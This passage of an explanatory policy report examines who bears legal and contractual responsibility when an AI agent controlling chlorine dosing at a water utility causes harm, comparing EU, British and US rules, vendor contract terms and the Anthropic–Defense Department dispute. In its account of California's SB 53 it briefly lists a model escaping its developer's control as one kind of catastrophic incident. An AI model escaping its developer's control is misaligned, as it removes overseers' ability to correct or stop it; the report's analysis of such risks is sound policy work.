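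A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter for open-ended agents, whose failures are often hard to foresee. It depends on what could have been discovered, not on what the company knew, so skipping a test that others knew how to run does not help an integrator.

The right to disclosure is limited by what records exist. The integrator can't disclose a log that the utility deleted after six months, and an injured person may take longer than that to find a lawyer. The customer can also sue the maker of a defective component, which could include the model's developer, but what the developer's records contain about one command at one plant will depend on how the integrator set up the agent.

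The directive protects people but not companies. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses. A utility that pays for emergency water after an overdose would therefore have to recover the cost through its contract with the integrator.

The directive is aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a claim that the utility supervised its agent badly falls under national law, usually without the new presumptions. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei argues for a new attempt, citing the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies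 clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the European Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to revive such rules.

### Britain: one accountable company for each car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than European law in making a single party responsible for an autonomous system. Before a car may drive itself, a company must satisfy the government that it can do so safely and legally without a person watching the road. The government must set its safety principles so that these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once authorised, the company remains responsible for how the car drives, and it commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they need. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The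 government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

A waterworks has no equivalent licence for its agent, but older laws already put a burden of proof on the utility. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A water company in England or Wales that supplies water unfit to drink has a defence if it can show that it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. A company that had given an agent control of the chlorine with no limiter and no record of testing would find it hard to prove either of these.

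These laws don't mention AI, so the utility can't avoid them by arguing that its agent isn't a safety component. Their weakness is that prosecutors usually ask for the proof only after something has gone wrong.

### The United States

American law has no general counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk duties. The nearest federal equivalent applies only to federal agencies, so it would cover an AI agent at a federal dam but not one at a city waterworks. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and power grids. An agency must test the system in advance, assess its likely impact, monitor it and provide human oversight, and it must stop using a system that doesn't comply. But the agency largely judges its own evidence, and its chief AI officer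 may waive a requirement.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to the developer, integrator and deployer alike. The injured customer still has the burden of proof, and each company may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another company was at fault.

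Three states have laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July that Illinois had become the first state to require annual independent audits of such developers. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028.

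These laws would do little for the water utility directly. California's law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If an agent poisoned a town because it misread a work order, the incident would probably fit none of them.

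The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before there are common standards to audit against.

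### Which rules reach the waterworks

The table compares these rules by who has to show what, and whether they would apply to one agent at one plant.

| Rule | Who must show what, and to whom | Before or after harm | Status in December 2026 | Reaches the water agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | The provider documents that the system meets the requirements, for national authorities | Before | Start on 2 December 2027 | Yes, if it is a safety component |
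| EU product liability | The injured person shows a court a defect, damage and cause, with help from disclosure and presumptions | After | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes, through the integrator or developer |
| British workplace safety law | The employer shows a court that it did all that was reasonably practicable | Usually after | In force | Yes |
| British self-driving law | The company shows the government that its vehicle is safe and legal | Before, with continuing duties | Full scheme planned for late 2027 | No |
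| US rules for federal agencies | The agency tests and assesses the system, mostly for its own officials | Before | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | Only at a federal plant |
| California's ban on the autonomy defence | The injured person still proves the case in court | After | In force | Yes, in California |
| State laws on powerful models | The developer publishes its safety framework and reports incidents | Both | California in force; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | No, only the developer's general risks |
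| White House accord | The developer hires an outside auditor | Before | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | No, only the developer's controls |

The rules for developers could still help indirectly. The utility might learn about a fault in its model from a published incident report, and an audit might show whether the developer tells its customers about updates. But a developer could comply with all of these rules without knowing that its model controlled a chlorine pump.

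When a law does apply to the plant, it mostly assigns blame after something has gone wrong. For a private or city-owned waterworks, only the AI Act's high-risk duties would require anyone to document in advance that this type of agent was safe enough. Even those duties don't require the utility to persuade a regulator that the agent is safe at its own plants, unless the utility has become the provider.

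### What the contracts provide

A utility can use its contracts to demand evidence that the law doesn't yet require. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD’s ACSC tell operators of critical infrastructure what to ask of their vendors. A water utility that followed the advice would want its contract to include these terms:

- The vendor explains every AI feature in the product and where the models run. It also supplies a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components.
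- The vendor reports any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as ordinary security flaws.
- The operator decides when to switch AI features on or off.
- The vendor states whether the product can run on the utility's own premises, without a permanent internet connection.
- The utility decides whether the vendor may train models on its operating data.
- Cloud contracts specify who handles security and incidents, and what the utility may audit.

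The duty to report improper actions is probably the most valuable of these. The agencies want vendors to disclose a fault as soon as there is an indication of one. A vendor that waited for confirmation could leave the utility exposed for months. The agencies' list of vendor terms does not mention notice of changes to the model itself. The law firm Pillsbury adds this term in its advice on the guidance, and the utility should include it in its contract.

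The utility also has a commercial reason to keep the non-AI fallback that the agencies recommend. The developer could suspend the utility's account, perhaps over an unpaid bill or a suspected breach of the rules, and the agent could shut off in the middle of a storm.

The agencies' advice has no legal force, and a vendor can refuse. The agencies also recommend defining everyone's responsibilities clearly, partly to avoid disputes over liability, but they don't say who should pay when an agent causes harm. Pillsbury expects that question to be hard to settle, because a court may be unable to reconstruct why the AI acted as it did.

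Developers' usage policies mostly impose duties on the customer. OpenAI's policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review. A utility that let its agent set chlorine doses alone would have broken that rule, however good its limiter, and the developer could cite the breach if an overdose followed. The rule resembles the agencies' advice to keep a human in the loop, but it doesn't require the developer to give the utility test results, failure reports or notice of updates.

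Such a clause might not release a developer from the AI Act's duty to help customers. The Act's exception applies only if the developer has clearly stated that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. The clause forbids only one way of using the model, and some of the uses it allows may count as high-risk, such as having an agent propose chlorine doses for an operator to approve.

Bargaining power will decide many of these terms. A national grid operator might get test access and a year's notice before a model is retired, while a rural waterworks will probably have to accept the standard terms, which can leave most of the risk with the customer. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan's terms for its AI agent make the customer bear any losses the agent causes. Small utilities could do better by buying jointly or using a shared set of clauses. The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish free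 model terms for contracts between the providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers.

### A developer that called its own model unfit

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted contract terms that let it use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. It objected to the weapons partly because, as its chief executive Dario Amodei argued in February, current models were not reliable enough to control them. The department held that the law and its own rules should govern how it used the technology, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

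At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Both interim rulings concerned the government's treatment of the company and did not decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

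No rule required Anthropic to show that its model was unfit before withholding it, or the department to show that any model was fit before looking elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break and said the agreement included safeguards on the same subjects.

If a developer refused to let its model set chlorine doses, a water utility could go to another developer. The usual contracts would not require the utility to tell its regulator or the next developer why the first one had refused. A regulator could easily fix this by requiring the utility to disclose any refusal, with the developer's reasons, in its safety case.
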